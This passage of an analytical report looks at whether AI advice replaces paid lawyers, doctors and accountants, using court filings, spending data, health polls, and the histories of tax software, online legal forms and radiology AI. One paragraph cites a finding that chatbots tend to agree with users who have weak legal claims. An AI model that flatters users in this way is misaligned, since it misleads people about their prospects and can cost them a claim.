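Debt-recovery firms in England have long sent template letters in bulk for small sums, so Garfield's £2 letter is only a modest change. Its £50 claim documents are more unusual because they replace work that a solicitor would do individually. In the small claims court, the winner generally can't recover the cost of a lawyer, so a business owed £3,000 often has no reason to hire one. Conventional solicitors have little to gain from matching Garfield's price, since few of them were earning much from these claims.

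Doctronic's $39 visit is cheap mainly because it is by video. Amazon's clinics charge $10 more for a video visit and less than $39 for a consultation by message. Large providers already charged similar prices for this kind of care. The new development in Utah is care with no doctor involved at the time, such as Doctronic's $4 renewals. Established hospital systems are only starting to offer it.

In tax preparation, the price of an answer has stayed far below the price of a checked service. FreeTaxUSA, for example, has prepared federal returns free for years and charges about $15 for a state return. Such programs mostly apply fixed rules and don't need a language model. H&R Block, an established tax preparer, has added an AI assistant to its paid software at no extra charge, but its offices still sell the checked service separately at a much higher price. Customers who would rather hand over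 their papers than answer a program's questions have kept paying for it.

Low prices may also not last. Doctronic's renewal fee would probably not cover the doctors' time it currently needs, and investors can pay the difference only for a while. Bench, a Canadian company, used software and a staff of bookkeepers to keep small businesses' books for a few hundred dollars a month. It shut down without warning in late December 2024, days before its customers had to close their books for the year, and another company bought it soon afterwards. A business choosing between Bench and a local accountant at twice the price would have had to count the risk of a shutdown as part of Bench's cost.

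## Whether people use AI advice instead of paid advice

Price indexes cover only people who still pay for advice. They no longer count a tenant who drops her lawyer or a patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash and cancels an appointment, so fees can keep rising while clients leave. Court records, household spending and polls of patients are a better guide to how many have left. By late 2026 they pointed to a lot of new use of AI advice and only a little substitution for paid advice, though modest substitution would not show up in them.

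### More people go to court alone

American federal courts keep the best records of self-representation, because clerks note whether each side has a lawyer. The share of non-prisoner civil cases with at least one self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It then rose from 11.4% in the year to September 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

Shah and Levy (2026) examined about 4.5 million of these cases in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. The courts received an average of 23,210 self-represented cases a year up to 2022 and 41,490 in 2025. The growth came from plaintiffs without a lawyer, who rose from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of defendants without one fell slightly. Defendants have to respond whether or not they can afford a lawyer, but plaintiffs can decide not to sue, so growth among plaintiffs is what we would expect if AI had made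 it easier to start a case.

The types of case also fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in 2025 with the 2010–2022 average.

| Type of case | 2010–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other statutory (includes consumer credit) | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
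| Social Security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The share rose most where a plaintiff has to write an account of what happened, which a chatbot does well. It hardly changed in patent and copyright disputes, which need expert evidence. It fell in Social Security appeals, where most claimants use a representative whose fee is capped by law. There was no increase in California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers aren't allowed to appear at the hearing.

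Other courts report similar growth. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving self-represented people in the year to June 2026, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures don't show whether AI contributed to the rise.

### Signs of AI in the documents

Shah and Levy also checked the complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for AI-written text. They ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

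This sample mixes complaints by lawyers with those by people who had no lawyer. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, because the public archive depends on uploads, mostly from attorneys, journalists and researchers. The sample therefore measures how much AI text reaches the courts, not how many people sued because of AI.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* studied only plaintiffs without lawyers. It measured the overall rise in about 2.8 million filings, then scored the text of 12,842 complaints in the two categories that had grown most, civil rights and other statutory cases. A complaint scored high if its sentences were unusually even in length, its vocabulary was unusually varied and it was full of terms that chatbots overuse. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so the paper counted only the increase above that level. By this measure, AI left visible traces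 in about 14% of freely written complaints and about 4% of those on a court's standard form. The measure would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote their own complaint.

A few habitual litigants filing more lawsuits can't explain the AI complaints. Among the freely written complaints, 79% of those with signs of AI came from someone who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. The growth also came disproportionately from people who could pay the $405 filing fee. Plaintiffs who can't afford the fee can ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. Some of the people who paid might once have hired a lawyer, but many people can afford the filing fee but not a lawyer.

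AI use may be even more common in local courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties.

### Prisoners as a comparison group

Something other than AI, such as the way clerks record cases, might have changed in the courts after 2022. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing prisoners with everyone else who filed in the same district. Both groups file under the same judges, but few prisoners can use a chatbot. About nine in ten prisoners have always filed without a lawyer.

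The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. For example, if the self-represented share of ordinary cases in one district rises from 12% to 17%, while the share of prisoners' cases falls from 91% to 90%, the estimate for that district is 5 − (−1) = 6 percentage points. A clerk's new coding rule that raised both shares equally would not affect the estimate.

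Zhang and colleagues estimate a rise across 89 districts of 0.3 points from 2022 to 2023, 1.5 from 2022 to 2024 and 6.6 from 2022 to 2025. They left out northern Florida because several hundred thousand lawsuits over military earplugs distorted the figures, and 2016 because a Supreme Court ruling led to a surge in prisoners' motions.

The 6.6-point estimate is slightly too high because the share for everyone else was already rising relative to the prisoners' share before ChatGPT was released. The prisoners' share had been falling by about 0.2 points a year for a decade. After Zhang and colleagues removed this earlier trend, the estimate for 2025 fell to 5.7 points, which is still about seven times the usual year-to-year variation.

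The comparison controls for causes that affect prisoners and other people alike, but not for causes that affect only people outside prison, such as consumer debt. Shah and Levy had no comparison group and do not claim to identify a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". None of the three studies examined both who used a chatbot and whether those people would otherwise have sued.

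### Debt, weak enforcement and unreliable detectors

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other reasons people end up in court without a lawyer. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Creditors sue these borrowers, who can't pay lawyers. Self-representation also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots.

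Debt is a weaker explanation for the recent rise than it first seems. If creditors were suing more people who couldn't pay for a defence, the number of defendants without lawyers should have gone up, but it went down. Debt could still lead some people to become plaintiffs, for example by suing a lender over a foreclosure. Georgetown Law puts the self-represented share at 14% in 2012, but it never passed 12.1% before 2023 in the figures that Zhang and colleagues use, which leave out a few districts.

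Georgetown Law's second explanation, weaker federal enforcement, is harder to dismiss. During 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that sue on the public's behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. People with a complaint about a lender or an employer had more reason to sue for themselves, and self-representation grew most in civil rights and consumer cases. The self-represented share had already reached 14.5% by September 2024, before the change of government, so weaker enforcement can't explain the whole rise. But more than three-quarters of the 6.6-point rise that Zhang and colleagues estimate came in the following year. Enforcement and AI could each have caused a good part of it, and the comparison with prisoners can't separate their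 effects.

Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which in other research wrongly flagged the work of people writing in a second language. Shah and Levy can answer this fairly well, because Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. But lawyers probably wrote most of those, so the test is weaker evidence about false alarms on complaints by people with little legal training or weak English. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers. A detector can also miss AI text that someone has reworded, which would make the true share higher than 18%.

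Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, says nobody has been able to show whether AI is causing lawsuits "that otherwise would not have come to court". Surveying new plaintiffs about what they would have done without a chatbot would help answer that question more than better detection of AI-written filings.

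### Whether these plaintiffs win

Most people who sue without a lawyer lose, and AI has not visibly changed that. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing, so recent and older cases had the same amount of time to finish.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | About 20% | 23% |
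| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

These results held steady while the number of cases doubled, though one would expect cheap drafting to bring in weaker cases and worsen the results. Settlements therefore rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some defendants probably paid a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill, but several hundred more people a quarter got a settlement.

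Cohen-Sasson is less encouraging. Among freely written complaints since ChatGPT, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others, even though the AI complaints cited more legal authorities. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots produce polished legal prose more easily than the specific facts a federal judge looks for, and that they tend to agree with a user who has a weak claim. The AI complaints led to a win in three of 47 judgments, or 6.4%, against 8.4% for the rest, which is too few cases to show a difference. (These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they count only cases that ended in a judgment for one side.)

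Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. AI complaints became more common each year, so on average they are newer. Many newer cases are still open, and those that have closed ended quickly, often by dismissal. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by using a 180-day window, and they find little change.

James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an opposing litigant who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thinks a lawyer would have recovered something for her. If she could have hired one, she lost the value of her claim by relying on free drafts instead.

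These findings also matter for fees, because AI has so far reduced the effort of drafting without closing the gap in results. In the earlier household example, lawyers keep most of their large cases when this happens.

### Lawyers lost few of these cases

Between 2022 and 2025, by Zhang and colleagues' count, cases with lawyers rose from 169,308 to 205,232 and self-represented cases rose from 22,234 to 41,377. If every extra self-represented case had come from someone who would otherwise have paid a lawyer, cases with lawyers should have dropped. But 2022 was a low point. Measured from 2019, cases with lawyers fell 3% and self-represented cases rose 62%.

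Self-represented cases grew by about 19,000. If all of those plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer, lawyers lost about one in twelve of the federal civil cases they would have had in 2025. The true share must be lower, because some of these people could not have found a lawyer at any price they could pay. Law360 Pulse describes one of them, Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager whose son had been rejected by several universities. About 80 lawyers and organisations turned down his discrimination case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one suit has partly survived an attempt to have it dismissed.

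New use of AI advice can also create paid work for lawyers. In 2025 only about 1,100 federal cases had no lawyer on either side. Many of the other people who sued without a lawyer faced an opponent who had one, although many cases ended before the opponent had to answer. The cases that continue have become busier. By mid-2025 a self-represented case produced 23 entries on the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 17 before AI, and a lawyer had to read most of them.

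### What households and companies spend on lawyers

American households are buying more legal services than the pre-pandemic trend implied. Zhang and colleagues adjusted official spending figures for changes in legal prices to measure the quantity of services bought. That quantity fell by about 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2019. The researchers extended that trend and measured how far actual price-adjusted spending was above it.

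| Year | Household legal spending compared with the 2010–2019 trend |
|---|---|
| 2021 | +8.7% |
| 2022 | +8.9% |
| 2023 | +6.6% |
| 2024 | +6.9% |
| 2025 | +12.1% |

Since the trend was falling, the 2025 figure is about 10% above the trend's 2019 level. Most of the jump came in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause it. If chatbots had been taking many clients from lawyers, spending should have fallen back towards the trend as hundreds of millions of people started using them. Instead, it moved further above the trend in 2025.

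Total spending on legal services is too broad a measure to detect small shifts from paid advice to AI. Households bought about $112 billion of legal services in 2025, in 2017 dollars. Even if all 19,000 extra federal plaintiffs would otherwise have paid a lawyer $50,000, the lost spending would be under $1 billion, less than 1% of the total. Similarly, if a tenth of the people who used to pay for a will now write one with AI, growth in divorces or injury claims could easily hide the drop in spending.

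Employment figures show no clear move of companies' legal work in-house since generative AI arrived. Among lawyers who work as employees in the private sector, 22.8% worked outside law firms in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before generative AI. The 2024 figure is about three percentage points below the level projected from the 2010s trend and about two points above the level projected from the flatter 2016–2022 trend, so whether in-house hiring looks slow or fast depends on which trend is used. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers.

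These employment figures end in 2024, when the best models could not yet do much of a legal department's work unaided. They are good evidence that chatbots changed little in their first two years, but we can't use them to judge 2026.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

The evidence in medicine comes from polls. West Health, a non-profit that campaigns for cheaper health care, sponsored the Gallup survey reported in its *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). KFF, a non-profit health policy organisation, polled Americans in February and March (KFF 2026) and again in May (KFF 2026). The Pew Research Center, also a non-profit, ran a survey in June for its *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

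| Poll | When | Adults surveyed | Share using AI for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025 | 5,660 | 25% have ever done so |
| KFF, first poll | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | 32% in the past year |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | 29% at least monthly |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | 34% ever do so |

The questions differ, so the last column can't show a trend, but KFF's monthly figure can, and it was 17% in June 2024.

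Most people who use AI for health advice give reasons that have little to do with avoiding a doctor. In the Gallup survey, which let people choose several reasons, 71% of recent users wanted a quick answer, 59% were preparing for an appointment and 56% were following one up. Only 14% said they could not pay for a visit, and 16% said they could not get to see anyone. In KFF's first poll, 19% of users called the cost of a doctor a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular doctor or an appointment as one. Among people with household incomes under $24,000, Gallup found that 32% had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

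People without a doctor are not the main users of AI health advice. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and most of the upper-income users presumably have insurance and a doctor. By contrast, 30% of uninsured adults in KFF's first poll had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, twice the share of insured adults. Most of those who asked did not go on to see a mental health professional.

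### How many people skipped a visit

The Gallup survey comes closest to measuring substitution. It found that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had skipped seeing a provider because of what the AI had told them. Raynes and Maese say in Gallup's own account, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, that the skipped visits were also in those 30 days.

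West Health and Gallup both say that about 14 million people skipped a visit, and neither explains how it got that number. By their own figures, 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The 14% applies only to recent users, who are a smaller group, so the number who skipped a visit should be below 9 million. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users. Some press reports were further off. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* applied the 14% to everyone in the poll, which would mean 37 million people.

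Even 9 million looks high. Americans made about a billion visits to doctors' offices in 2019, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or about 85 million a month. If 9 million people had each skipped a visit in one month, doctors would have lost about a tenth of that month's visits, and insurers would have noticed. In April 2025 UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, cut its profit forecast partly because its older members were seeing doctors far more than expected. That was half a year before the survey, and people over 65 use chatbots least, so UnitedHealth's experience doesn't refute the poll. But people are poor judges of what they would have done, and "provider" can mean a nurse or a therapist as well as a doctor.

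The survey also didn't count the doctor visits that chatbots add. Chatbots tend to rate problems as more urgent than they are, so some users must have gone to a doctor because the AI told them to. The Chinese hospital trial could not measure whether chatbots add or prevent visits, because all its patients already had an appointment.

KFF asked only whether people who had consulted AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, and 58% did while 42% did not. Compared with Gallup's 14%, this suggests that most of those who did not see a provider would not have seen one anyway. Some had trivial questions, and others had a problem they would have left alone. The second group got advice they would otherwise have gone without. Whether it helped them depends on how well lay people and chatbots work together, and in the British trial they did not work together very well.

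Substitution need not lower doctors' incomes. Where patients wait weeks for an appointment, somebody else takes the slot that a chatbot user gives up.

### Taxpayers and small firms

Accounting has no equivalent of the court records, and the better evidence concerns tax software, which long predates chatbots. Americans have been able to prepare a simple tax return on a computer, cheaply or free, for more than two decades. Professionals still submitted more than half of the individual returns the Internal Revenue Service received electronically in 2025.

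Some taxpayers have moved towards paid help. Intuit reported that revenue from TurboTax Live, the version of its tax software in which an expert answers questions or prepares the whole return, grew 47% in its 2025 financial year, to $2.0 billion. The total doesn't separate customers who left a local accountant for something cheaper from those who had used TurboTax alone and decided to pay for a person, though there were probably some of each. People who wanted only an answer already had cheaper ways to get one, which suggests that these customers wanted more than that.

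In a 2025 survey by Intuit, which sells the bookkeeping program QuickBooks to small businesses, about two-thirds of small American businesses used AI regularly. That includes using it to write advertisements and emails, and the figure doesn't show whether these businesses still pay an accountant.

Substitution is hard to see when an accountant's yearly fee covers quick questions. A café owner who wonders whether she can deduct the cost of a van might once have phoned her accountant for a five-minute answer. If she asks a chatbot instead, the accountant's income stays the same. It would fall only if she stopped paying for the yearly accounts or for advice billed by the hour.

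### How much need goes unmet

New use is limited by the number of people who need advice and go without it, which is large in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress funds to support legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. The corporation uses this estimate when it asks Congress for money, and some of these problems would not have justified a lawyer's time even if the lawyer were free. But even a much lower figure would leave far more room for new use than for substitution.

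People don't always recognise that a problem is a legal one. In the same survey, low-income Americans sought legal help for only about a quarter of their legal problems. A lawyer's price can't deter someone who never thought of asking one. A chatbot may reach these people better than a cheaper lawyer would, because a tenant can describe a damp flat to it without knowing that the law is relevant.

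State courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, have more unmet need than the federal courts that researchers have studied most. In a 2015 study of ten urban counties, the National Center for State Courts found that both sides had a lawyer in only 24% of cases. Typically, a company with a lawyer was suing an individual without one. If people in that position now use AI to answer a debt claim, no lawyer loses a fee. But Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies already use AI to file debt suits in bulk, so AI may increase the number of people who need a defence as well as help them write one.

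The Internal Revenue Service estimates that about one in five workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages, don't claim it. Free AI advice could be worth thousands of dollars to a family that would never have paid an accountant to check whether they qualify.

The need for advice is greatest in medicine outside rich countries. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full access to essential health services in 2021. In the United States, about 27 million people have no health insurance. Few people in either group pay for much medical advice now, so most of their medical questions to chatbots won't replace paid advice. But a chatbot can't examine them or supply drugs, and many of the 4.5 billion also lack clinics and medicine.

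## How long earlier technologies took to change professional work

Professionals have lost few clients to AI in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but that may be too short a time to judge. Tax software has been on sale for about 40 years, online legal forms for 25, and modern AI programs that read medical scans for about ten. Each could do a useful part of a professional's job early on, so their histories show how quickly clients and professionals respond to such tools.

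### Tax software

In 1989 an American with a home computer could buy TurboTax for $75, plus $40 for a state return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *PCs Make 1040s EZer* (1989), the program chose the forms from the user's answers, did the arithmetic and printed a complete return. A rival program, Ask Dan, also gave advice, including warnings about 16 kinds of gift that taxpayers couldn't deduct. But only about 15% of American households owned a computer.

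The federal version still cost $74.95 in 2009, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but inflation had cut its real price by more than 40%. In early 2026 PCMag listed a version that handles itemised deductions at $49, about a quarter of the 1989 price after inflation. About 37% of filers had returns simple enough for the free edition.

| Tax year | Paid preparer | Taxpayer using software | Taxpayer working by hand |
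|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 51% | Under 8% | 41% |
| 2003 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| 2024 | At least 53% | At least 41% | At most 6% |

The shares for the first two years come from Toder's *Changes in Tax Preparation Methods, 1993-2003* (2005). The last row uses the IRS's *2025 Filing season statistics* (2025), which don't show who prepared the 6% of returns filed on paper.

Tax software mostly replaced preparing returns by hand. While software's share of returns tripled, the share done by paid preparers also rose by 11 percentage points. Toder credits cheaper computers and a more complicated tax code, which gave people a reason to use software or a paid preparer. H&R Block's *Form 10-K* (1999) shows that the company's American offices prepared 12.9 million returns in the 1995 season and 15.8 million in 1999. Since 2003 the paid preparers' share has fallen by at most nine points, or less than half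 a point a year.

Preparers also used software. People did over 67% of 1997 returns on a computer, according to Sailer, an IRS statistician, and home users can account for only a minority of those. The number of people who signed returns as preparers fell from 1.23 million in 2004 to 0.66 million in 2013, according to Langetieg, Payne and Vigil's *Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, while the number of paid returns stayed near 80 million. Most of the drop was among people who signed fewer than five returns a year, some of whom were probably helping relatives. In 2011 the IRS also began requiring preparers to register. The number who signed five or more returns fell by about 16%, and they handled nearly a quarter more returns each.

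Their pay is harder to trace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for all accountants and auditors at about $50,800 in 2004 and $81,700 in 2024, a fall of about 3% after inflation, but that group includes many people who do no tax work.

Customers at a tax office were buying speed, a guarantee and credit as well as a calculation. In 1999 H&R Block usually finished a return in under an hour while the customer waited, promised to pay any penalties and interest caused by its preparers' mistakes, and processed 2.8 million loans against customers' refunds. A good preparer can also save the client money. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025) compared preparers by following clients who moved between them, and found that a preparer who was one standard deviation better cut a client's tax rate by 0.5 percentage points. That is worth $500 a year to someone who earns $100,000, but the better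 preparers also charged more.

These reasons still seem to hold. In the year to June 2026, H&R Block's revenue from returns that its staff prepared rose 6%, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Revenue from its do-it-yourself products hardly changed.

Politics delayed a free government tool for filing taxes. Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of* describes an agreement with tax companies that barred the IRS from offering one until 2019. The industry spent more than $39 million lobbying on free filing between 2006 and 2023. Few people used the IRS's tool, Direct File, when it opened. *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA), reports that about 32 million taxpayers in 25 states could have used it in 2025. Only 751,000 opened an account, and 59% of those never filed through it. Managers blamed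 February 2025 news reports that the tool had already closed, as well as a lack of outreach.

The Treasury suspended Direct File that October, citing low use and high cost. The IRS had spent $16.2 million on it in the financial year up to May, more than $50 a return, although serving extra users would have cost very little. Free filing through companies has also declined. Crandall-Hollick and Boddupalli report in *We Don’t Know How Many People File Their Taxes For Free* that Intuit prepared 8 million free returns in 2025, down from 10 million a year earlier.

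### Online legal forms

LegalZoom began selling legal documents on the web in 2001. A customer answers questions, software fills in a will or the papers that create a company, and someone who isn't a lawyer checks the result. Moxley (2015) explains that the company avoids the cost of hiring lawyers by stating that it is not the customer's lawyer.

In 2020 LegalZoom's prices started at $69 for a will and at $99 plus the state's fee for forming a company. Crazy Egg's later *LegalZoom Review* lists basic company formation at $0 plus the state's fee, and a registered agent, who receives a company's official mail, at $249 a year. LegalZoom now earns its money from the services it sells alongside basic formation.

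LegalZoom had served over two million customers by the time Moxley wrote, and over four million when HiiL, a justice research organisation in The Hague, studied it. In the papers for its 2021 stock market listing, the company estimated that it had formed about a tenth of the new limited liability companies (a common legal form for small businesses) in the United States in 2020. Reaching that share took 19 years, even though forming such a company is mostly a matter of filling in forms.

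HiiL also repeats the company's estimate that somebody writes a will on its forms every three minutes, or about 175,000 wills a year. Yet 51% of American adults had a will in a 2005 Gallup poll, and 46% did in 2021. Many people put off writing a will for reasons other than price.

Lawyers' regulators fought LegalZoom for years. North Carolina's state bar told the company to stop in 2008, and the two sides didn't settle until 2015. LegalZoom agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates and to tell customers that forms don't replace legal advice. Schindler (2012) suspects that lawyers who write wills were protecting their practices from cheaper competitors more than protecting the public.

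The rules did more damage to Avvo Legal Services, which used lawyers, than to LegalZoom's forms, which come without one. Avvo sold fixed-price legal work online and took a fee from the lawyer for each job. Several state bars decided that this arrangement broke their ban on sharing fees with non-lawyers. Avvo closed the service in 2018, and customers lost a cheap way to hire a lawyer, while LegalZoom's forms stayed on sale. Barton and Rhode, two American law professors, use Avvo's service as a case study of how regulators respond to new technology.

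It is hard to find much effect on lawyers. The American Bar Association counted about 1.05 million of them in 2001 and 1.32 million in 2024. Their median pay, like accountants', rose slightly less than prices between 2004 and 2024. William Henderson, a law professor at Indiana University, found that law firms' income from individuals fell by nearly $7 billion, or about a tenth, between 2007 and 2012. Online forms may have contributed, but those years also included a deep recession and a collapse in house sales.

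Some lawyers were happy to lose the smallest jobs. One lawyer, writing on the legal news site Above the Law, describes sending clients such as a lawn-mowing business to free forms or LegalZoom. The lawyer tells undecided clients that LegalZoom saves little once they count their own time, and that its fee doesn't cover legal advice or malpractice protection.

### Reading medical scans

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". In a longer quotation in Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that within five years AI would do better than these doctors, who interpret scans. He added that "it might be ten years", and ten years have now passed.

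The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about reading images, and it came true early for some single findings. In 2017, a Stanford program called CheXNet beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The advice also depended on radiologists doing little except reading images, and on the number of scans not growing much.

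American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements*, which summarises an analysis in the magazine Works in Progress. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employs 55% more radiologists at its main site than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune. Works in Progress gives a lower estimate of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average. That is a rise of about 9% after inflation.

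The tools took over only part of the work:

| Task | What the approved tools typically did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one named problem, such as a stroke | Often matched a specialist | Everything else the scan might show |
| Reporting on a whole scan | Covered one finding or a few | Comparing it with older scans and the patient's history |
| Choosing and supervising scans | Sharpened images, sorted urgent cases first | Deciding which scan a patient needs |
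| Advising other doctors | Little | Explaining an uncertain result and what to do next |
| Biopsies and other procedures | Little | The procedure itself |

Hospital radiologists in Vancouver spent about 36% of their time interpreting images, according to a 2013 study. If AI did all of that and nothing else, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Growth in scanning of 4.5% a year would use up the extra capacity in about ten years.

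Radiologists worked much faster after hospitals replaced film with digital images. The number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, according to Works in Progress. Future growth may be slower. The American College of Radiology's research institute expects the use of imaging to grow by 17% to 27% by 2055, and the number of radiologists to grow by about 26%.

Payment can matter more than accuracy in whether a technology is adopted. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists used such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported that the programs had not made readings more accurate. Medicare pays nothing extra for most newer tools, so a hospital has to recover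 the cost by saving staff time.

Fear of errors also slows adoption. Dark Daily names liability as one of the obstacles. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would have no radiologist to share the blame for a missed tumour. A model that does well at the hospital that trained it also often does worse on another hospital's scanners and patients.

Only weak evidence supports the argument by Marit Health, which publishes data on doctors' pay, that Hinton's forecast caused today's shortage of radiologists by frightening students away. Hospitals filled 97.6% of 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). In a survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, which RT Medical summarises, only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice of specialty, though students may have worried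 more in the late 2010s. The number of training places limits the supply of radiologists more directly, and Congress has capped most of Medicare's funding for them since 1997.

Hinton told The New York Times (2025) that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Why the record may mislead

All three tools did one narrow job. TurboTax in 1989 could not answer a letter from the IRS, LegalZoom's forms did not show a customer whether a will was the right document, and a stroke detector could not read a knee scan. Professionals therefore had decades to shift to the remaining tasks. A general model can attempt most of those tasks too, and it improves within months, as the rising scores on Harvey's legal tasks suggest. The maker of an approved scan reader, by contrast, may need new clearance for a significant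 change.

If AI did all the reading of scans and half of everything else, each radiologist could handle about 3.1 times as many patients. Demand growing at 4.5% a year would take 26 years to catch up, instead of ten if AI did only the reading. The argument that growing demand will keep professionals busy holds only while they still do most of their other tasks themselves.

General AI models have spread much faster, because people can use them without waiting for an office to adopt them. ChatGPT reached about 900 million weekly users in under four years, while tax software took ten years to grow from under 8% of returns to 25%.

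Like AI chatbots, TurboTax and LegalZoom sold directly to the public, so direct access alone may not speed up change much. Americans have been able to prepare their own tax returns on a computer for 37 years, and more than half still pay a preparer. Some pay to avoid gathering papers and answering a program's questions. A chatbot that reads photographs of receipts and asks about whatever is missing could remove much of that effort, so their past habits are a poor guide to what they will do. Others pay for a guarantee, or for somebody to deal with the IRS if something goes wrong. Better answers alone would not replace that, so the pace of past change is a better guide for these customers.

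A patient can upload an X-ray to a chatbot, but she can't order a CT scan or operate on herself. Most patients depend on a hospital for these, so hospitals' purchasing, insurers' payment rules and regulators' approvals will still affect how quickly AI changes medical care.

Tax returns are a good place to look for faster change than in the past, because the law lets anyone prepare their own and the share prepared by paid professionals has moved slowly. The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) show that professionals submitted 53.4% of the electronic returns filed by early May, compared with 53.7% a year earlier. A fall of several percentage points in spring 2027 would be strong evidence that AI is changing people's habits faster than tax software did.

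## How far professionals have adopted AI, and the effect on hours and jobs

Lawyers, doctors and accountants have adopted general AI tools much faster than taxpayers adopted tax software. In 2026 surveys, well over half of these professionals said they use AI at work. Their working hours have changed little. The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is that employers of all kinds have hired fewer young people into work that AI can partly do.

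### Any use, weekly use and work for clients

Published figures for AI use at work run from about 20% to 98%, mostly because the surveys ask different people different questions. In early May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses said they had used AI for any purpose in the past two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 33% of firms in professional services used AI at the end of 2025. That category mixes law and accounting firms with advertising agencies and engineers. In a separate survey of workers, 62% of people in the sector used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be right because most American firms have only a few employees, while the large firms that employ most of the workforce are more likely to use AI.

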